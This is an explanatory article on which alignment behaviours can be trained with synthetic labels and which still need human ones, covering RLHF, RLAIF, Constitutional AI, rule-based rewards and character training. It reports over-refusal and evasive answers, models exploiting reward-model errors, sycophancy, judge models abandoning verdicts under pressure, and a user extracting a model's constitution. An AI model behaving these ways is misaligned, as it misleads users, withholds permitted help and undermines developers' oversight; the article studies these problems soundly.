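# Which alignment behaviours can be trained on synthetic data, and which still need human labels

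## How do human labels and synthetic data enter alignment training?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Alignment training comes later and teaches it to do these things, using examples of good behaviour and judgements about which of several behaviours is better. In the early 2020s people produced nearly all of this material, but other language models now produce much of it.

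A human label is a person's recorded judgement of a model output, made for training or testing. Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, chose or scored in a person's place. It costs far less than human labels, but researchers have not settled where it is good enough. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, reports that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data in academic experiments, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The laboratories may be overpaying, or the experiments may test the wrong behaviours. To find out, we first need to know where each kind of data enters training.

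### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) laid out three stages for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and most later work follows them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a convenient example to follow through these stages, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is.

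In the first stage, a person writes a demonstration, which is the answer they would like the model to give. Training on it (supervised fine-tuning) makes the model more likely to produce that text. OpenAI's team used about 13,000 prompts in this stage, and about 40 contractors wrote the answers. Demonstrations are slow to write, and there is no single correct text to copy for qualities such as tone or politeness. Liu and colleagues point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and the second stage relies on this.

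So the model now produces two answers to the prompt. In the survey's example one answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person picks the Ramaphosa answer, and the record of that choice is a preference label. It is a thin piece of information. It does not tell the developer whether the chosen answer is correct, only that it beat the alternative, and it leaves open whether the name or the caveat decided the matter. (These two answers came from different models. Developers usually want both from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in their habits of writing, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook.)

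OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons.

The pairs then train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

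P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that a labeler picks Ramaphosa 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would raise this to 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a reward score is meaningful only relative to another. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual label. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose Ramaphosa and 1.31 if they chose Zuma, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

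The last stage uses no new human labels. The model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 in OpenAI's case, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from the model from the first stage. Without the penalty, the model tends to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

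*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the best model under this penalised objective determines the reward. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model makes that answer than the starting model did, plus a constant that cancels within a pair. A developer can substitute this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

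### When a model supplies the label

Even in ordinary RLHF, then, a reward model trained on human labels for other answers scores most of the answers that the language model learns from. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model instead of a person also makes the comparisons used to train the reward model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the term, left every step after labelling as it was in RLHF.

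A judge model compares two candidate responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave the judge a short description of the task, sometimes a few worked examples, then the prompt and the two candidates, and finally text asking which was better. They took the probabilities that the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one. Judges tend to favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt (the smallest model they tried chose the same position in 56% of cases even after they swapped the candidates), so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This produces a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which the reward model is trained to match. Human labels rarely keep this much detail. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early RLHF work, people marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used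 only which response they preferred.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used a cruder method with a newer open model. Their judge voted 32 times on each pair, with the candidates in random order, and they took the majority vote. Lee and colleagues also tried a method without pairs. During reinforcement learning, a judge rated single answers from 1 to 10, and the probability-weighted average rating became the reward, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 would give 7.5 before rescaling. This method needs no reward model, which would become less accurate as the answers it scored drifted away from those it was trained on.

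A judge needs a statement of what "better" means, which developers usually write down. A constitution is a written set of principles that a model uses to produce critiques, revisions or preference labels. Under one principle in Anthropic's constitution, the better reply is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for grading responses to one prompt or one kind of task. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, and one criterion is that the response lists exactly five.

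### Where people come in

Human labels are one of several ways in which people shape the result. The full list runs roughly in the order of training:

- Principles: someone decides what the model should be like and writes it down, in a constitution or in instructions to labelers.
- Prompts: someone writes the requests on which the model practises, or real users do so without meaning to. InstructGPT's came mostly from OpenAI's customers.
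- Demonstrations: someone writes model answers.
- Labels: someone compares or scores outputs.
- Seed examples: someone writes or labels a small set of cases (seed data) from which a model generates many more, or which sit in a judge's instructions as worked examples.
- Rubrics: someone writes the grading criteria, or writes the instructions by which a model drafts them.
- Final evaluation: someone decides whether the finished model is any good.

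The phrase "no human labels" usually means that a developer has removed people from one step of training and kept them in all the others. In Constitutional AI, the standard example, Bai and colleagues trained a model to be harmless without any human labels of harm. But the researchers wrote 16 principles, and hand-written examples showed the model how to critique and revise. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts designed to bait a model into harmful answers, and a model then produced another 140,335 by imitating examples. The reward model also trained on 135,296 human comparisons, all of them about helpfulness, and the process began with a model that had already been trained to be helpful using human feedback.

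People also did the final evaluation, making more than 18,000 comparisons. The researchers changed what counted as success with a one-sentence instruction to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an equally harmless one that dodges the question. Crowdworkers in an earlier round had no such instruction and rewarded dodging, which trained the model to dodge. The finding about harm labels still holds, and later work extended it. But experiments on synthetic data nearly always show only that a particular kind of human label was unnecessary, which is a much smaller claim than that people were unnecessary.

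### What a label costs

Most of the interest in synthetic data comes from the desire to save money, and the price of a label depends heavily on how hard the judgement is. For easier judgements, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares people with GPT-5.2 at flagging hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for marking what a text approves or disapproves of. For harder ones, *JudgmentBench* (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess legal work and valued their time at about $48,500 for 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives prices for models that check one response against one criterion at a time.

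| Judgement | Cost from people | Cost from a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech or not | $0.083 | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Sentiment towards aspects of a topic | £0.41 for three annotators | $0.0025 (self-hosted) to $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Better of two replies or summaries | $1.30–$1.55 | $0.010–$0.019, including writing the pair | Banerjee and colleagues |
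| Preference labels in general, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | Lambert |
| One response against one rubric criterion | no figure | $0.0004–$0.004 | *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* |
| Quality of legal work | about $16 | no figure | *JudgmentBench* |

Ordinary preference labels cost around a hundred times as much from humans as from models, though in 2023 Lee and colleagues put the gap at a little over tenfold. Some of these figures are rough. Banerjee and colleagues estimate the human price by dividing the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset by the number of examples in it. Their synthetic price covers small open models, and nearly all of it pays for the 32 votes. A top commercial model can cost close to what crowdworkers do. The figure for GPT-5.2 Pro is $0.36 per example, which assumes 10,000 tokens per example at list prices.

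The quoted price of human labelling also understates its full cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether readers take "they" to mean one person or several, paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples. The cost rose to $93.33 per 100 usable examples because the study still had to pay unreliable workers whose labels it discarded. Commercial buyers also face a large minimum order. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and the early batches most likely to be thrown away. A team with a half-formed idea will therefore try it with a judge model before buying human labels.

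### Noise and bias

Human and synthetic data differ in quality as well as price. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic preference data is low-noise and high-bias.

Noise is random error, and combining more labels reduces its effect. If each labeler independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. Bias, in Lambert's sense, is systematic error, which repeats in the same direction on the same kind of case. If a judge favours the longer answer whenever the topic is medical, asking it 32 times repeats the mistake and makes the label look more reliable, and a model trained on its labels learns to write long medical answers.

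The available figures fit the part of the rule about noise. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, an average of 92% of the judge's votes on chat replies and 88% on summaries matched its own majority vote, compared with 73% agreement among OpenAI's labelers. But the judge's figures measure one model's consistency with itself, while OpenAI's measures agreement between different people, whose disagreements may partly reflect real differences in what they want. A judge can also be consistently wrong, so Banerjee and colleagues used human labels to check the separate judge that graded their finished models.

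The low-bias half of Lambert's rule is less certain. Anthropic's crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers all erred in the same direction, so collecting more labels under the same instructions would have made the model evade more reliably. Human labels are therefore not always low-bias, and how far the claim holds probably varies by behaviour. Where Lambert's rule holds, extra human labels should keep improving the model after extra labels from the same AI judge have stopped helping, which an experiment can check.

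## What would make a preference hard to synthesise?

Human labels can be worth buying even when more synthetic labels would help just as much. A developer who has only 500 synthetic preference labels will probably gain from another 500 of any kind, because the model is short of data. If human labels still help once synthetic labels are plentiful, people are contributing something that the judge model cannot.

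Let Q(h, s) be a trained model's score on some behaviour, under a fixed test, after training on h human labels and s synthetic ones. The human labels then contribute

G(h, s) = Q(h, s) − Q(0, s)

Human labels are replaceable if the gain from adding them shrinks to nothing measurable as the amount of synthetic data grows, and complementary if that gain stays above some positive amount however much synthetic data there is. Suppose that adding 1,000 human labels to 1,000 synthetic ones raises a model's score from 60 to 66. If adding the same human labels to 100,000 synthetic ones raises the score only from 75 to 75.1, the human labels are replaceable, and the earlier gain came from a shortage of data. If it still raises the score from 75 to 80, they are probably complementary, though no finite experiment can prove it.

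Human labels may have a different effect when combined with synthetic labels than when used alone. Banerjee and colleagues found that adding synthetic data stopped helping early, while adding human data kept improving the model, but mixtures of the two usually did worse than the better source alone. So a model's continued improvement with more human data does not show that combining human and synthetic data would work better than using either alone.

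### One answer per behaviour, judge and group

G depends on the behaviour, on the judge model that made the synthetic labels, and on whose judgement the test treats as correct. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) show how much each of these matters, although they compared labels and did not train models on them. They took 20 datasets in which at least three people had labelled each item, drew three human labels per item, and replaced one with a model's. They then compared agreement among the labels before and after the replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A judge model passes if they can be statistically confident that it raises disagreement by less than 10%.

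With a standard prompt, the 18 judges passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs. Every judge passed it on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed it on a set about persuasion. With its best prompt, Gemini-3.1 Pro passed it on 16 of 20 datasets, while the smallest Llama model passed it on 2 of 12.

In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, which recorded the labelers' age, education, gender and race, the judges' results depended on which group of labelers they were tested against. Four judges passed against the whole pool, but three of them, including Gemini-3.1 Pro, failed against the Latinx labelers. A developer who tested only the whole pool would have missed those failures. Only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, passed in all 13 groups.

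Passing the test means doing about as well as a typical labeler, which may be a low bar. In the original version, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model passed if it did about as well as or better than at least half of the individual labelers. As Omar and colleagues acknowledge, neither agreement nor a pass can reveal a mistake that the judge shares with the labelers. A judge could also fail the test and still train a good model if its mistakes were random.

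### Why more labels may not help

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of replies, and the shorter reply is better in only 100 of them. A person picks the better reply 70% of the time, both in those 100 pairs and in the other 900. A judge model is right on 98% of the 900, but it always picks the longer reply in the 100, so it gets all 100 wrong. The judge still looks much better on overall accuracy, because it gets 882 pairs right and the person gets 700.

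Now nine people label every pair independently, and the developer takes the majority. The 90% accuracy given earlier for such a majority is the chance that at least five of the nine are right:

Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9, or 0.901

The panel gets about 901 pairs right, including 90 of the 100 where the shorter reply is better. If the developer asks the judge nine times instead, the judge still gets 882 right, but none of those 100.

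Training has a similar effect even with one label per pair, because a reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs. If human labels favour the shorter reply 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that reply a score advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Noise in those labels makes the true preference look weaker than it is, but collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise. The judge's error is systematic, so adding more of its labels pushes the score difference further in the wrong direction.

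*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the judge's reward for a response x as R*(x) + δ(x), where R* is the true reward and δ is a bias that is the same every time.

One might hope to cancel δ by using several different judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried this with nine models from seven families, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

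k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Preference pairs gave much the same result, with about two effective votes, and there the best single judge beat the panel.

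These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may err more independently. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of synthetic labels for e-commerce, reports a similar figure of about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt. That panel still beat each of its members, so adding other models' judgements helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent.

Human labels are not independent either. Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth four to six independent votes, so nine real people would probably fall short of the 90% in the example. Kohli also used the majority view of 100 people as the answer key, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct.

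Human labels can correct a judge's systematic error, but mixing them into the synthetic data may not be enough, because the judge's labels can far outnumber them (10,000 to 100, for example). In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead have the judge label the same pairs as the people. They compute the training loss on those pairs with each set of labels, then subtract the difference (judge minus human) from the loss on the large synthetic set. In a simple case, if the judge prefers the longer reply in 80% of the shared pairs and people prefer it in 60%, the developer subtracts 20 percentage points from the judge's rate on the synthetic set. (The full method also adjusts for differences between the replies in the two datasets.) Human labels that add nothing when mixed in may therefore help a good deal as a correction, so anyone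 reporting that human data is replaceable should state how the developer combined the two sources.

### Three reasons a judge model may fail

A model judge may get a kind of case wrong because the relevant knowledge was not in its training text, because its verdict does not reflect knowledge it has, or because the person has no settled preference until they choose. Sorting the evidence by these causes is useful because the remedies differ, though one failure can have more than one cause.

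A preference can be hard to synthesise because the model judging the outputs lacks relevant knowledge. The nurses on a ward may know that one patient's family wants bad news put bluntly, but a model comparing two draft letters cannot know this if nobody has written it down, however large the model is. The nurses could supply the knowledge by labelling letters, but they could also add one sentence to the model's instructions, so missing knowledge creates a need for human input but not necessarily for labels.

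Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, derives a limit on what a judge can achieve when some of the knowledge is missing. Young assumes that a response's true safety is the sum of a part that the model represents internally and a part that it does not. Let ρ be the correlation between the represented part and the truth, and σ the spread of true safety across responses. However good the constitution, training on the model's own judgements then falls short of the best achievable safety by at least

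(1 − ρ)σ / √π

A choice between two random responses illustrates the formula. Someone who knew which was better would gain 0.56σ on average over picking blindly. A judge with ρ = 0.8 would gain 0.8 times as much, or 0.45σ. More labels from that judge would not close the 0.11σ gap, because they do not change ρ. A more capable model might have a higher ρ if the relevant knowledge was in its training text and the smaller model had failed to learn it. In that case, the need for human labels would be temporary.

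Young also explains why a model may know more about values than its writing shows. It learns a great deal about right and wrong from its training text, but most of the text it learns to predict has nothing to do with values. Prompting the model with a constitution draws on that knowledge directly. In Young's toy example, the direction that governs the model's ordinary writing has an overlap of 0.1 with true safety, where 1 is a perfect match. The direction that a good constitution activates has an overlap of 0.95, and training on the resulting judgements raises the model's own overlap to 0.63. With a bad constitution, the overlap falls to −0.40, and the model comes to prefer unsafe answers. This account assumes that values correspond to straight-line directions inside the model, which has some experimental support for refusals and much less for subtler preferences.

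*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model's verdict can fail to express its view. Wu had 15 models choose between two responses, then told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When Wu described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model gave way in 91% of cases. The models could evidently recall their verdicts but abandoned them anyway. Ordinary labelling does not involve pressing the model to change its verdict, so the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how often it spoils labels.

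The prompt matters in ordinary labelling too. When Omar and colleagues let each judge use its best prompt, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95 out of 201. The model presumably already had the knowledge in those 24 extra cases, although some of the gain is luck, since a judge with up to five attempts has more chances to pass. Better prompts or further training can fix such failures, so the failures are weak evidence of a lasting need for people.

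It is often hard to tell whether a judge lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't express it. On the Loneliness dataset, human agreement was 0.90, but it fell to 0.61 when the best judge replaced one person. The labelers clearly shared a standard that the judges did not apply. The judges may never have learned it, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out, and the scores fit both explanations.

Unsettled preferences are different, because the person may not yet have a preference for the judge to predict. Someone choosing between two drafts of a wedding speech may realise only while reading them that they want the funnier one, and might have chosen differently on another day. Wu looked for this in labelling by asking 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. Four times, the page showed each person a response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants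 missed 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The swaps do not prove that these people had no preference. They may have forgotten a text they cared little about, and some of them gave reasons that fitted their original choice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They also found that, for 18.6% of prompts, dropping the least consistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

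Unsettled preferences do not always require a person. If a labeler has no view and clicks at random, it does not matter whether a judge can reproduce the click. If someone would choose A over B in 75% of settings, as in an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a model could learn the 75%. A person is hard to replace only when their own choice settles the matter. In the wedding speech example, a model may guess the choice correctly before the speaker has made it, but the guess does not replace the speaker's decision.

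### What the label is for

Whether a correct guess is good enough depends on why the developer wanted the label. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles a label can play. It may extend the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to consider. It may be evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or it may carry authority because of who gave it, so that the developer has reason to follow it even when they disagree.

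| Role of the label | Coyne's example | Who should give it | Should labelers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Excited or neutral tone | People who judge as the designers would | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether a medication dose is correct | People with relevant expertise | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Repeating offensive words from popular music | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not necessarily |
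| Authority | Saying who won the 2020 US election, or refusing to answer | A random, representative group | Not necessarily |

Real datasets often mix these roles. OpenAI's team wrote that they aligned InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened labelers for agreement with themselves, which is an example of extension. But they also told labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, a labeler could take this to mean company policy, community standards or their own opinion. A judge model trained on such labels learns a mixture of all three.

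Human labels are easiest to replace with a model's when their role is extension, which means applying the designers' own judgement to more cases. The designers know what they want, can write much of it in a constitution, and can overrule any label they dislike, so their principles and spot checks can replace thousands of human labels.

Evidence can in principle come from a better source than the usual labelers. In one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, made up of photographs with known correct labels, people were right 94% of the time, and nine of 45 combinations of model and prompt did at least as well. Developers have no reason to prefer the human label in such a case, except as a check. The same applies to evidence about a community's views. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at judging what their community thinks, and a model could be too, though the normal way to find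 out is to ask a representative sample.

On Coyne's account, a single crowdworker has no authority over a chatbot, but a representative group might if the developer agrees to follow its decisions. A model that accurately predicts the group's labels does not gain that authority, just as a polling firm that predicted every vote correctly would not have held an election. But the group does not have to label anything. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chose the principles and a model applied them, so authority may require public participation without requiring human labels.

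There is a serious case that accurate prediction is enough. If a model predicted every label that the group would have given, training would produce exactly the same chatbot. People also often act on good guesses about one another's wishes, as when a friend orders for someone who is late to dinner. Even in jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne classes under authority, the developer decides which kinds of people should sit on the jury and the system predicts how they would vote.

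But the late guest can send the dish back, while someone whose wishes a model has predicted usually can't reject the prediction and may never learn of it. Someone also has to check the predictions by asking real people, with enough from each group to catch failures like the one among Latinx labelers. Coyne also worries that developers can avoid responsibility for their own decisions by claiming that the public made them. Predicted votes would make this easier, since the developer also picks the model and writes its prompt.

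The disagreement is about whether people are owed a good result or a say in it, and measuring G can't resolve that. A perfect predictor would make G zero and human labels replaceable in the sense defined here, but someone who believes people have a right to a say would still want to ask them. The case for prediction seems strong for tone and style, since few people mind who decided. It is weaker for contested political questions, where the losing side may accept a result only because they had a vote.

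## Which behaviours have been trained without human labels?

Published methods that use no human labels train models to be harmless, to refuse according to detailed rules, to keep a stable character, to resist a user's mistaken opinions, and to behave well when acting on their own. Most of these methods target behaviours for which human labels would only have extended the developer's own judgement, in Coyne's sense.

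### Harmlessness

Constitutional AI is the oldest of these methods. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then used a standard request to have the model identify anything harmful in its reply, and it answered that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They next asked it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it advised against hacking. They ran this cycle of critique and revision four times on each prompt, with a randomly chosen principle each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

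That model then wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model picked the less harmful answer in each pair. This produced 182,831 synthetic preference labels to use alongside the human labels for helpfulness.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. For the largest models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well, so these models could evidently write a harmless answer when asked.

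Crowdworkers rated the finished model as more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. But those labels came from the earlier round that rewarded evasion, while the final raters had instructions to mark evasion down. The result therefore does not show that a model judges harm better than people with the same instructions would.

The synthetic labels also had faults. When training went on too long, the model became harsh with users or added stock reassurance. For example, it told someone who had asked whether white people are superior that "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. A judge that reasoned step by step before choosing nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, so they also limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained model's answers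 less extreme.

Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness mostly because they wanted to show that the technique worked, and one behaviour was enough for that. They expected that a pretrained model and extensive prompting could produce helpfulness without human feedback too, but left this for later work. Harmlessness was a sensible place to start because the human labels for it had just gone wrong. The method also needed a model that could follow an instruction to criticise itself, and in 2022 they had obtained one by using human helpfulness labels. Their choice is therefore not evidence that helpfulness needs human labels and harmlessness does not. Later experiments have tested helpfulness directly.

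### Refusals that follow written rules

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. A company with a product usually wants more exact rules. Under a policy OpenAI's researchers wrote for one experiment, the model should briefly apologise and refuse when asked for criminal advice, reply more warmly when someone mentions self-harm, and help when someone wants to classify hateful text.

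Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke this policy into statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A judge model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward for a response is then

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human helpfulness labels, φᵢ is mostly the judge's probability for statement i, and wᵢ is that statement's weight. (A few of the φᵢ combine several statements into a category such as "ideal".)

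Setting the weights requires examples of better and worse responses, which a model can generate. It wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. If a request deserved a refusal, the four might be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that gave the forbidden content. The researchers knew the correct ranking in advance because they had specified the faults. They still labelled 518 responses by hand to check and improve the judge's instructions.

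For comparison, they trained another model on human safety labels. The annotators had worked on similar prompts for months, and they rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then assessed the finished models without knowing which was which:

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
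| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules and a judge model | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it gives needless refusals and unsafe answers equal weight. By that measure, the model with no safety training beats the one trained on human labels. A developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than five needless refusals might well choose the human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the judge model rated 69% of answers safe with no safety training, 96% with the rules and 99.8% with human labels.

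Much of the human baseline's trouble came from how the team collected the labels. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model barely learned that refusing could be wrong, and the first model trained with it refused every safe request in the test. The team repaired the data by inserting refusals by hand, and the table shows the repaired version. Some annotators also preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Mu and colleagues could fix a mistake in the rules by editing a sentence, but fixing one in the human data could mean collecting the data again.

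The same experiments come close to measuring G, the gain from adding human labels to plentiful synthetic data. On a smaller model, the team applied the rules on top of a reward model that had also learned from the human safety labels. F1, which here measures the balance between safety and over-refusal, was 93.9, against 94.1 for the rules alone, so the human labels added nothing measurable. But the share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 77% to 84%, and human labels without the rules reached 94%. These are single training runs graded by a judge model, but they suggest that human labels may still improve how a model refuses when they no longer improve its decisions about when to refuse.

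OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the method as working "without extensive human data collection". That is accurate, but the method still relied on people to write the policy, label 518 responses and supply all the helpfulness preferences.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught the text of its safety policy to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The developer puts the relevant part of the policy in the model's instructions and has the model reason about a request and answer it. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters the results. The developer then deletes the policy from the instructions and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model must learn to recall the policy unprompted. Reinforcement learning follows, and the second model supplies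 the rewards.

People write the policy, but no one labels the reasoning or the answers. In one example, a user hid a request for help with untraceable payments in a letter-substitution code. OpenAI's o1 decoded it, recalled the rule against helping people evade the police, and refused. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at accepting harmless ones. But o1 was a more capable model with time to reason, and OpenAI did not report results for a version trained on human safety labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the synthetic data contributed.

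### A stable character

A model has to show its character in every answer, even on subjects the character's designers never considered. Anthropic and OpenAI train for character but have not published their full methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of character training and tried it on three small models with 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one.

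The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character. One for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without seeing it. The researchers then trained the small model with Direct Preference Optimization, always treating the larger model's answer as the better one, so no person or judge model had to compare the answers. Next, the small model generated 10,000 reflections on itself (one prompt asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography) and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, and the researchers trained it on those as well.

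The researchers tested whether the character would last by having the original, untrained model answer first in its usual bland voice. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model replied. A classifier tried to identify the intended character from that reply. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only on the larger model's answers, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models also trained on their own writing. The trained models also usually kept their character when told to stop role-playing, while models given a character only through a prompt often dropped it.

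These are good results, but models did all the grading. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the training answers and also judged which responses were more coherent, a circularity the researchers acknowledge. They showed that a character can be distinctive and durable, but not that people would find the loving model loving, and they recommend asking human raters.

The recipe works equally well for bad characters. The malicious constitution included giving plausible but misleading advice, and training on it lowered Llama's score on a truthfulness test from 45.9% to 34.1%. Any goodness in the trained model must therefore come from the people who wrote the statements. Maiya and colleagues revised their statements after seeing how early models turned out, and wrote several prompts by hand for each one.

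### Disagreeing with the user

Human ratings can encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, so there is a particular reason to look for another source of training data. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used a template to turn entries from 17 public datasets with known answers into claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim. The right response depended only on the claim, so a model trained on enough of these examples should learn to ignore the professor's opinion.

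This works only if the model can tell whether the claim is true. Otherwise the correct responses look random, and the model may learn to answer at random. The researchers therefore tested each model on the claims without the professor and removed any it got wrong. A 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on their arithmetic test with this step but behaved erratically without it.

That test consisted of 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, the larger models rejected the sums when asked neutrally but accepted them when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with them. After training, they rejected nearly all of the sums in both cases, although the training data contained no arithmetic. The improvement was much smaller on questions about politics and philosophy with no correct answer, where the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10% less often.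 The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum after training. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had been guessing about the claims, so the filter could not help it.

Nobody labelled an answer as sycophantic, but the method reused public datasets, many of which people had labelled for other purposes. It also covers only one kind of sycophancy. It does not cover, for example, overpraising a weak business plan for a user who hopes for praise, because no public dataset records how much praise the plan deserves.

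### What developers now say about their own training

Anthropic's 2022 constitution had 16 short principles. The current one, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). In late 2025, a user extracted an earlier version of the text from Claude Opus 4.5, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was part of the model's training.

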